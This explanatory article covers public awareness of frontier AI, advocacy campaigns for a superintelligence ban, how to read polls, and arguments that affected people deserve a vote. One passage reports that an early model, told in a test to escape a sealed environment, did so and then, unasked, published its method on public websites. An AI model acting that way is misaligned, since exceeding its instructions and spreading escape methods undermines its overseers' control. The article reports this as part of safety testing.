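# Public awareness of frontier AI development, and whether the public has a right to know and to vote on it

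## Frontier AI and what it means for the public to be aware of it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do most of that work. Some of their leaders have said that the technology could end in catastrophe. A small community of researchers and campaigners argues that nobody has properly told the people who would bear this risk about it, or asked them whether to take it. Others answer that such decisions belong with governments, experts or the companies themselves. The dispute is partly about principle and partly about what people in fact know, what they want, and whether knowing more would change their minds. Most of the evidence on these factual questions comes from the United States and Britain.

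"General-purpose" distinguishes these systems from those built for one task, such as a chess program or a spam filter. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), an Australian government summary, explains the term as AI that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images. The definition includes "at a given time" because newer systems quickly overtake the most capable ones. Anthropic's most capable public model in February 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6. By November the company was offering Claude Fable 5.2, and Opus 4.6 was several generations old.

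Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has announced building it. In surveys, "superhuman AI" means roughly the same thing. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who leads the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), conceded that there is no standard definition. Bourgon suggested picturing the gap between a person and a mouse rather than the gap between Einstein and an average person, and said that most of the leading companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence, with chatbots as a stepping stone. Some critics consider this talk marketing. Bourgon replied that the companies' leaders were saying it long before they had anything to sell, and that few businesses have advertised a product by warning that it might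 kill everyone. This is a fair reason to think the leaders are sincere, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

AI safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and organisations, including MIRI, that warn of catastrophe from advanced AI and press for precautions. They think everyone has a stake in its development. People use intelligence to shape the world by inventing, planning and persuading, and a system far better at all of these would, in Bourgon's view, probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor. If its builders could steer it, they would hold enormous power over everybody else. If they could not, the system's own goals would prevail, and many advocates think humanity might not survive. Either outcome would affect people beyond the company's customers and country. Bourgon answers the objection that the cleverest people do not run the world now by arguing that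 "intelligence" here includes strategy and persuasion, and that abilities found separately in people could occur together in a machine.

### One model, from training to release

The case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows who learns of a frontier model and when. Much of the detail comes from the model's system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that a system card is a technical report in which a developer describes how it built, tested and deployed a system.

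During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Its developers then shape it into an assistant during post-training. Throughout this process, only the developer's staff know how capable the model is becoming. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. This worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had done so.

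Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February. Mythos was then an internal model, meaning an AI system that a company has built and may use itself but has not released. Such a model can still pose risks to people outside the company. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer environment and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure but public websites. It had not gained access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), so it could not have run independently of the company. But Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

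Anthropic then gave the model to external groups, including government organisations, for testing before the announcement. They looked at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at harmful manipulation and at loss of human control. Anthropic told the technology newsletter Platformer that it had also briefed senior US officials on what the model could do (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Some early-access customers were trying the model too.

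The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos model by accident, when a reporter at *Fortune* revealed on 26 March that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a searchable online store. One was a draft blog post that described Mythos as the most powerful model the company had ever developed and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft had headings and a publication date. The company evidently meant to announce the model at some point, so the leak changed when the public learned of it and from whom.

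Anthropic gave its own account on 7 April, when it published the system card and announced that it would not release the model generally. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the company did not want attackers to have it. It gave access only to roughly 50 partners for defensive work, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations. Ordinary users first got a model of this class on 9 June, when the company launched Fable 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) describes its safeguards, which passed risky requests to a weaker model.

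The public learned of Mythos 30 days after its first internal use, could read the company's account of it at 42 days, and could use something comparable at 105 days.

This is one launch by one company, and the order is not fixed. Governments do not always see a model early. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). METR, an independent evaluation group, did test that model, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes. Not every model reaches the last stage, either. In August Anthropic disclosed a system it calls Model 2, which was more capable than anything it had released by then. Staff were using it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to *Anthropic details unreleased Model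 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company had no plan to release it at the time, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026). So people can know that an internal model exists without being able to try it, and how much else they learn depends largely on what the company chooses to publish.

### Telling people, hearing them and letting them vote

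Someone who says that the public "deserves a say" in all this may mean any of several things.

The mildest demand is that companies and governments should tell people what they know. It rests on a right to know, which means that whoever creates a serious risk has a duty to share what they know about it with the people exposed. The leaflet in a medicine box meets a duty of this kind. Patients who read it had no part in licensing the drug, but they can decline to take it. Someone who dislikes what they read in a frontier AI model's system card can stop using the product, but cannot opt out of a catastrophe. Information alone therefore protects people less from frontier AI than from medicines, which is one reason advocates seldom ask only for information.

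A more demanding claim is that those in charge should listen to the public and give weight to what they hear. People can be heard through elected representatives or public consultations. In a planning inquiry, for example, residents object and an inspector listens, but the inspector or a minister makes the decision.

The claim that people should decide by binding vote is more demanding still. The phrase "right to a say" can mean either being heard or voting, which makes it easy to argue that people should be heard and then conclude that there should be a referendum.

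One can believe that the public has a right to know about frontier AI without believing that it has a right to vote on it, or the reverse. Someone might think that Anthropic should publish everything it safely can about Model 2 but that a referendum on the model would be absurd. Someone else might favour a vote without full disclosure, much as voters choose between defence policies without reading classified files. The same evidence can also strengthen the case for one right and weaken the case for the other. If most people turn out to know very little about frontier AI, that is a reason to tell them more, but many people would also consider it a reason not to hold a vote, or at least not yet. Concern about information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm, is a reason not to publish the details of an unpatched software flaw, but hardly a reason not to listen to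 what people think of the companies' plans.

The Mythos launch illustrates the gap between informing the public and consulting it. Anthropic had told the public a good deal by April. Before widening access in June, it spent several weeks working with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, which gave those groups some opportunity to be heard, while the general public had only a document to read.

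### Three kinds of awareness

In its weakest sense, "public awareness" means having heard of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks US adults how much they have "heard, read, or seen" about it. In the June and July 2026 survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 5 per cent said "nothing at all". The question measures self-reported exposure, so a person who has read fifty articles about pupils cheating on homework can truthfully answer "a great deal". The answers are also not very stable. When the centre asked the same people about four months apart, the correlation between their two answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some of them had no doubt heard more in between, but part of the change is probably noise.

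Knowledge of what current AI systems can do goes out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its November release, the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (write it out so that a computer can check every step). Someone who formed a view by trying a free chatbot two years ago has real knowledge, but of a much weaker system.

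Public awareness also includes knowing what the companies aim to build and what they fear from it, which takes no technical skill. The main facts are that several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence and that some of them say it could go catastrophically wrong. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Years of daily chatbot use would not teach anyone this, but a single news report could teach it even to someone who has never used a chatbot.

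Advocates who complain that the public is uninformed mostly mean that people don't know about the companies' aims and fears. That complaint can be true even if nearly everyone surveyed has heard of AI, and a finding that few people can explain how a language model works is not evidence for it.

### How to read a poll

Nearly all the evidence on what people know and want comes from surveys, which find their respondents in different ways. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. The Annenberg survey uses a panel recruited this way. In an opt-in panel, people sign up, often for small payments, and the pollster picks a group of volunteers that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

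Random selection is what makes the margin of error meaningful. A sample will miss the true figure by some amount through luck alone, and probability theory predicts how large the miss is likely to be. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a pollster ran the same survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters normally quote it for that case. Annenberg interviewed 1,320 people, which gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/1,320), or about 2.7 percentage points.

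Annenberg nonetheless reports a margin of 3.48 points, because its sample, like every real one, needed correcting. If too few young people answer, for example, the pollster gives each young respondent extra weight. This restores the balance but makes the result depend more on fewer people, which increases random error. The design effect measures that increase. Annenberg's is 1.67, meaning that random error has 1.67 times the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. Margins grow with the square root of the variance, so the 2.7 points for a simple random sample become 2.7 × √1.67, or about 3.5. The 1,320 interviews carry about as much information as 790 would in a simple random sample.

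Results for smaller groups have wider margins of error. The survey included 213 adults under 30, and with the same design effect, a result for them alone could be off by nearly 9 points. Changes over time are also uncertain because both surveys contain error. Between early spring and summer, the share of Americans saying that government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have changed.

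This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to an opt-in panel. Pollsters can weight for age or schooling because they know how the population divides on them, but they can't weight for whatever makes some people volunteer for online surveys, which may well be related to how those people feel about technology. A "±3 points" printed under an opt-in poll is the margin of error for a random sample of that size, and the poll's real error could be much larger. Researchers can still use such panels to compare versions of a question. If they randomly give each half of the volunteers a different version, the comparison is sound for those volunteers, even if neither half represents the country.

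Even in a probability sample, the margin of error accounts only for chance differences in who is selected, not for leading questions or people who refuse to take part. It also applies only to the population sampled. Annenberg's figures cover adults in the United States, while the risk the advocates describe would affect everyone.

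## How AI safety advocates came to address the public

AI safety advocates were wary of a mass audience for most of the field's history, and they have been arguing about outreach for more than twenty years. Some of them now buy adverts warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In its early years, it predicted that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". It expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI safe. In 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called this a fundamental error. He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful systems and build them for profit and power, whatever the researchers wanted, unless a strong public movement forced them to do otherwise.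 A reader brought up the exchange again in 2026, in the discussion of a fundraising proposal first titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

The community nonetheless stayed very cautious, possibly too cautious, according to *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a guide for would-be communicators. Its members feared that someone who first heard about AI catastrophe in a sloppy video might dismiss the idea for good. For this reason, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, publishes one only if it will be the best on its topic. Members also feared that an alarmed public might demand rules that did nothing about the main danger. Some researchers thought that mass outreach would work, if at all, by spreading false beliefs that happened to favour caution, and they did not want to win that way.

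Others answered that the honest case is simple. If experts disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, they argued, people don't need technical knowledge to prefer risking a needless delay to risking extinction. This is a good argument as long as the chance of extinction is more than negligible, but experts disagree about that too.

The most serious worry was that warnings would speed up the race. Warning people that AI could give its owner overwhelming power also gives them a reason to build it, which makes the warning an information hazard. Critics in the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* argue that this has already happened, and that raising awareness of AI risk led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. They point to Elon Musk, whose early emails expressed fear of extinction and who responded by helping to start OpenAI. The example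 is a good one, but it concerns a handful of entrepreneurs and researchers who were in a position to found a company, so it is weak evidence about how the general public would respond to the same warning.

### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March, and millions of people tried a capable AI system for the first time. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories added that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. No leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads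 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many prominent researchers.

After that, the public had already formed a first impression, and advocates could no longer protect it by staying silent. Further outreach could only make that impression better or worse informed. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* gives this as its reason for relaxing the old caution.

Within weeks, however, some in the community worried that they had succeeded too soon. They thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. Until then, they expected people to see the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms, but nothing like extinction. By 2028 the fuss of 2023 would look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would feel foolish just as the real danger approached. People who held this view advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI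 will arrive, and to avoid picking fights with researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers might seem to have been right.

The usual reply was that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the warnings foolish. Sceptics pointed out that impressive systems that seem harmless could make people less willing to listen. It is not yet 2028, but so far political interest has grown. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before.

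### MIRI changes course

MIRI turned to the public largely because it had lost hope in research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their builders intend) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. The change had started in 2023 with a TED talk and an article in *TIME* whose title said that a pause was not enough and that "We Need to Shut it All Down". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI placed policy and communications above research. It saw communication mainly as a way to influence policy, but also considered candour a good default and a way to make its concerns respectable topics in politics.

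Duleba wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes that nothing less will prevent catastrophe, which helps to explain its bluntness. Policymakers mostly deal in compromise, but MIRI has little reason to open with a moderate request because it thinks any compromise would be fatal.

MIRI made expanding its communications team a major focus. In September 2025, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. In October, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which made public buy-in a condition for developing superintelligence.

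### Beliefs that would astonish people

Some of the fears that advocates want people to know about are held by the AI companies' own staff. The fundraising proposal mentioned above came from ControlAI, a campaign group, in April 2026. In the final version, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that anyone who goes to a house party in the San Francisco Bay Area will get a sense of how many company researchers worry about extinction and organise their lives around it, yet don't discuss it publicly. They also recall a US senator asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he had been thinking of jobs when he once said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman did not correct the senator and went on to talk about employment.

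Advocates see telling people about such beliefs as a duty, because the risk falls on everyone, and as a good tactic, because most people would be shocked. The two motives came into conflict in late 2023, when a campaign against responsible scaling policies began running adverts that quoted company leaders' own warnings of catastrophe. Under these policies, AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. The campaigners considered the policies inadequate.

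Some advocates disliked the adverts. Company leaders had spoken openly about the danger, as advocates wanted, and these critics argued that they would stop if their remarks were used against them. They compared the situation to a repeated game, in which a player does better by cooperating until the opponent stops and only then retaliating. Defenders answered that the companies had already stopped cooperating by scaling up systems that might wipe out humanity. They said people are right to be outraged when a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade or two and keeps building anyway. Both sides agreed that the public should know how likely the leaders think catastrophe is, but disagreed about using that knowledge to damage a particular company.

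Later events fit the critics' prediction but don't prove it. Miotti and colleagues complain that company leaders constantly soften their language, and cite a remark by Anthropic's head of growth that the company adjusts its communications to seem "less over the top". Ordinary commercial caution could explain this softening just as well. Companies also still speak candidly at times, as Anthropic did that same month in the warning in its Mythos Preview system card.

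Shock may also do less than advocates hope. Some leaders of frontier AI companies think the race is inevitable and would go worse without them, as da Rui and Fournes note in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A public that learned everything the leaders believe might find that persuasive too. The paper's claim that AI research would stop tomorrow if everyone believed what the leaders believe can't be quite right, because the leaders do believe it and carry on.

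### ControlAI and the awareness gap

ControlAI started in October 2023 and wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Working backwards from that goal, Miotti and colleagues argue that only governments can negotiate a ban, and that the officials who would do it rarely take bold positions on their own. These officials respond to legislators, colleagues, the news and the likely results of the next election. Awareness of extinction risk must therefore be widespread, so that pressure comes from many directions and nobody can dismiss it as one faction's concern. The awareness must also be specific, because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and people who only vaguely dislike AI would settle for half-measures.

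ControlAI says people are unaware because nobody has told them, a problem it calls "the awareness gap" in a report on its work in 2025 (ControlAI, 2026). Nobody had explained extinction risk to most of the lawmakers it meets, and most had not heard of the 2023 statement. In the group's experience, lawmakers easily understand the idea, and one honest conversation often wins their support. The figures below come from ControlAI and from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment that compares its campaign with others in Britain.

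| Measure | Number | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers briefed, all countries | 279 | March 2026 | ControlAI |
| Members of the US Congress met in person | 18 | April 2026 | Miotti and colleagues |
| UK parliamentarians who signed its statement | 125 | 5 May 2026 | *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* |
| People who contacted lawmakers through its tools | over 30,000 | April 2026 | Miotti and colleagues |
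| Messages those people sent | over 200,000 | April 2026 | Miotti and colleagues |

This is a lot of access for a group that had fewer than 15 staff in 2025. In Canada, a single employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months, and parliamentary hearings followed. The British signatures are less impressive as evidence of support for a ban, because the statement contains no call for one and a politician who opposes a ban could still sign it. Its signatories mention the risk of extinction, warn that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and urge the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sit at Westminster, fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, and the other 32 belong to devolved legislatures.

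In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Out-Law News, a legal news service, notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

The public has so far played a small part in these results. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers and journalists, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* attributes only about five to ten signatures to them. Nearly all the other signatures came from meetings.

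Reaching the public directly would cost far more. Miotti and colleagues estimate that an average person must see each key message at least seven to ten times to remember it. With a total budget of $50 million a year, they would spend about $16 million on adverts. They cautiously estimate that this would show every American adult an advert only about three times. They consider it more realistic to aim for a tenth of adults, who would each see the adverts about 30 times. The plan could therefore succeed while most Americans heard its messages only from the people it had reached, or not at all.

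The group put its chance of securing a ban at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year and about 30 per cent with $500 million, and admitted in a footnote that these figures were mostly gut feeling. Readers objected that such a forecast needs either an argument or a record of accurate forecasting. The authors changed the title, which had included the 10 per cent figure. They explained that two of them had considered the main obstacles, guessed separately and reached similar numbers. This adds little support for the estimates, because two colleagues who share a theory would be likely to agree.

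### PauseAI and the need for voters

PauseAI, which also began in 2023, organises volunteers and protests in more than 15 countries and spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. It wants a pause on developing advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. Da Rui and Fournes agree with ControlAI that most people are "oblivious" to catastrophic risk, but they doubt that informing politicians is enough. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, believes it and does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and no voter has asked for action. As a real example, they say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with them at their Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

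PauseAI's claim is about politically risky decisions, such as taking on an industry the government is courting, and no campaign has yet tested it on one. In Britain, ControlAI won many politicians' signatures through briefings and few through voters' emails. That seems to count against the claim, but signing a statement carries little political risk.

PauseAI's following is still small. When it appealed for funds in 2026, its largest protest had drawn 300 people, in London. Around 1,000 attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds through London behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. PauseAI tries to keep its distance from general anti-AI protest. It uses demonstrations to show politicians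 how many voters care, and it fears that a reputation for rebellion would damage its credibility.

### Too alarming, too hedged, or the wrong audience

In the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one critic argued that briefing politicians repeats the mistake that produced OpenAI. Because AI amplifies power and politicians seek power, the critic said, a government that fully understood what AI could do would race to build it for military use and social control. The critic thought advocates should organise ordinary people and be ready to overrule those in power.

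ControlAI replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research whatever anyone tells them, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which favours caution. It added that a superintelligence nobody can control would not give anyone power. This answer works only if politicians believe both that AI will be immensely powerful and that it will be uncontrollable. A politician who believes the first but doubts the second has a strong reason to race. Another participant had talked to two state-level politicians about AI and found one sensible and the other worried about America winning the race. Someone cited atomic weapons as a danger that politics had limited, and a critic pointed out that politics had also created them.

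Advocates also disagree about tone. Some think that extreme confidence drives people away. A speaker who says extinction is 99 per cent likely may be reasoning correctly from a long list of assumptions, but most listeners won't listen to them all and will conclude that the speaker is a crank. These advocates fear a repeat of the American debate over climate change, in which much of the public grew more sceptical as the scientific evidence became stronger.

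Others say that the community hedges too much. They complain that when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, fellow advocates responded by explaining that things were not so simple, and so wasted their best chance yet to start a public argument. Most people will give the subject only a few minutes, while the community's newsletters run to thousands of words. These critics propose frightening people first and adding the qualifications later. That might well get more attention, but it gives up the candour that MIRI and ControlAI both claim as their method, and anyone who later discovered the missing qualifications would have reason to distrust the rest.

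Critics within the AI safety community accuse ControlAI's leaders of dishonesty, saying they deliberately blur extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti, its founder, answered with a list of public statements about extinction going back to 2023. The group did campaign against deepfakes in its first year, and it defends that campaign as sincere. It has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024.

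Another complaint is that advocates have hardly tried to reach the public. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major AI safety organisation has done any coalition-building or activism, and media for ordinary people have only recently appeared. A little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington named after the MIRI book, fewer than work in AI safety. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that there is probably little time left to slow AI down, and that grassroots and communications work may be the most underfunded part of the field. Gates founded a group that does this work, so the argument is partly an appeal on behalf of former colleagues.

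### Whether the public already knows

By late 2026 some advocates no longer thought public ignorance was the main obstacle. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. Wiblin thinks the issue lacks salience, meaning that voters worry about AI but do not yet rank it among their top concerns, so politicians can safely neglect it.

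Eight months earlier, ControlAI had written that awareness "barely exists". Both can be right, because Wiblin is describing a general worry about speed and ControlAI a specific belief about extinction. But they lead to different campaigns. Advocates should tell people that superintelligence might kill them if people have never heard this. If most people are already uneasy, telling them again will achieve less than getting them to act, so Wiblin urges readers to talk to friends, post their views and contact their representatives.

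A third possibility is that people are worried but don't realise that others are too. Miotti describes much of ControlAI's work as building common knowledge, so that people know that other people know. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell for a similar purpose. Members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it, perhaps by ringing bells across a city at eight every evening.

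The newest campaigns have also moved away from ControlAI's insistence on a single message. Humans in Control (2026), a cross-partisan American group that started in January, wants to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 election, and one of its principles is that AI should help people, not replace them. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, led by online video creators who claim a combined 300 million-plus subscribers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Its appeal mentions the end of humanity alongside scams, deepfakes and artists having to compete with copies of themselves. More people have experienced those harms first-hand than have thought about extinction, so the campaign may well recruit faster than ControlAI has. ControlAI objects that supporters who join because of deepfakes may be satisfied with a law against deepfakes.

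## The case that affected people should decide

Campaigners against superintelligence need public support in order to win. Many of them also think that people have a right to decide the matter, whichever way they decide, and some philosophers with no campaign to run agree. Their case, which is the most demanding version of the right to a say, goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would transform the lives of nearly everyone on Earth, and might end them.
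2. Its arrival is not inevitable. People are choosing to build it and could choose not to.
3. Nobody may make a choice like that for other people without their agreement.
4. The people making it now are a small number of executives, researchers and investors, and they have not obtained anyone else's agreement.
5. Therefore they should not build superintelligence unless the people it would affect agree.

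The moral case depends mostly on the claim that nobody may make a choice like building superintelligence for others without their agreement, though a sceptic could also doubt that superintelligence is possible or that anyone could prevent it. Defenders of the claim support it in three ways, each with a different idea of agreement. Under the all-affected principle, people agree by voting. In the philosophy of risk, agreement usually means the consent of each individual. In arguments from political legitimacy, a people agrees by authorising something through its institutions, which need not involve a vote on the question itself.

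### A vote for everyone affected

The all-affected principle is the view in democratic theory that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It comes from the Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its modern appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is for giving people a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. People want this because without a say they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can't control.

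The political philosopher Robert Goodin developed an especially ambitious version in 2007. As restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011), it gives the vote to everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect. Goodin includes possible decisions because the people a vote actually affects can depend on its result. If a company's plan to build superintelligence were put to a vote, a yes would affect everybody, while a no might affect only the company's staff and shareholders. If only those actually affected could vote, nobody could draw up the electoral roll until the votes had been counted. Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone whom some outcome might affect, and accepts that nearly everyone in the world should then, ideally, vote on nearly every question.

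Goodin's version of the principle would give Peruvians a vote on Norwegian school holidays, and many people will think it must therefore be mistaken. Superintelligence is an unusually good case for the principle because this objection doesn't apply. Peruvians clearly have an interest in whether humanity survives a project in California. Someone can therefore reject Goodin's version as a general theory of democracy and still accept what it implies about superintelligence.

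The case for giving everyone an equal vote is less obvious. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. On most questions, this would make votes very unequal. If one possible outcome is that everyone dies, people's stakes are much closer to equal, although a child would lose more years of ordinary life than a pensioner.

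Goodin also puts a limit on what voters may decide. One purpose of democracy is to protect people's lives, liberty and property, and making that protection depend on the outcome of a vote would defeat that purpose. If a majority voted for genocide by a correct procedure, a democrat would have no reason to respect the result. Risking everyone's life to build superintelligence differs from genocide because its supporters hope everyone will benefit, and democracies do permit some risks to life, such as those from motorways and wars. Still, if Goodin is right about the limit, a vote might be necessary before anyone builds superintelligence but not sufficient to justify it.

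### Permission from each person

If someone points a revolver with one bullet in its ten chambers at a stranger and pulls the trigger, they have wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't go off. John Oberdiek explains such wrongs by arguing that imposing a risk on people removes safe options they would otherwise have had, and so reduces their control over their own lives, even if no one is injured. Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people's actions.

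In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres complains that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems without anyone's permission while predicting that AI would soon take everyone's job. Torres also quotes an old remark by Sam Altman about a plan to let people around the world elect representatives to a governance board. Altman explained that an outsider would want to know, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

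Requiring consent to every risk would forbid ordinary life. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and a baker's oven could burn down the street, but neither drivers nor bakers ask permission from everyone they put at risk. Hansson therefore allows the presumption to be overridden when the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians put up with cars partly because they also depend on ambulances and deliveries, and because the rules of the road protect them too.

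Frontier AI fits this description badly at present. If superintelligence killed everyone, a farmer in Bangladesh who has never used a chatbot would die along with the shareholders. If it went well, the shareholders would own part of it, while the farmer would have no guaranteed share of the gains. A company or government could in principle change that, for instance by guaranteeing everyone a fair share. So on Hansson's approach, much of the complaint is about how the risks and benefits are shared, and something other than a vote might answer it.

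### A democratic green light

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions for other people, and a wise dictator may decide well without having it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) and a fuller essay, *AGI and Democracy*, they object that public debate has been almost entirely about guardrails, or rules to limit AI's harms. They want a "democratic greenlight" first, because the public has never settled whether it wants AGI at all.

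Several companies have invited public input on how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome the results but do not think consultation is enough, because whoever invites input also controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. They expect the public interest to conflict with investors' interests at many points, such as the choice of training data. Lazar and Pascal think that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the money will determine its agenda, however the company is structured. They would like a large public research programme alongside the private ones.

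Lazar and Pascal's most distinctive argument applies even if AGI poses no risk of extinction. They suppose that AGI is safe, obedient and better than people at designing and enforcing rules. Schools, employers and government agencies would then have good reason to let it run things. If it did this well, people would be tempted to let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually to set society's priorities. Self-government would then have ended without anyone seizing power. They argue that keeping humans formally in charge would not help much, because decades of research on automation suggest that people who are supposed to step in only at critical moments do it badly.

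If such a handover were permanent, Goodin's theory would count against it even if a majority supported it. Goodin holds that a sovereign people may not bind its successors. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument about slavery, which holds that the reasons for respecting people's choices don't apply to a choice to give up all future choice.

Lazar and Pascal call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI on their own authority, but this is not self-evident. Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet. Democracies leave most invention to private initiative, within laws that elected representatives can change, and a legislature that could stop a technology and doesn't has arguably made a decision. Lazar and Pascal can reply that AGI would disrupt society more than any earlier invention, and that countries have held back human cloning. If they are right about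 the disruption, the comparison with the printing press fails. But their conclusion then depends on a forecast about AI as well as a principle of democracy, so people can accept the principle, reject the forecast, and see nothing undemocratic in what the companies are doing.

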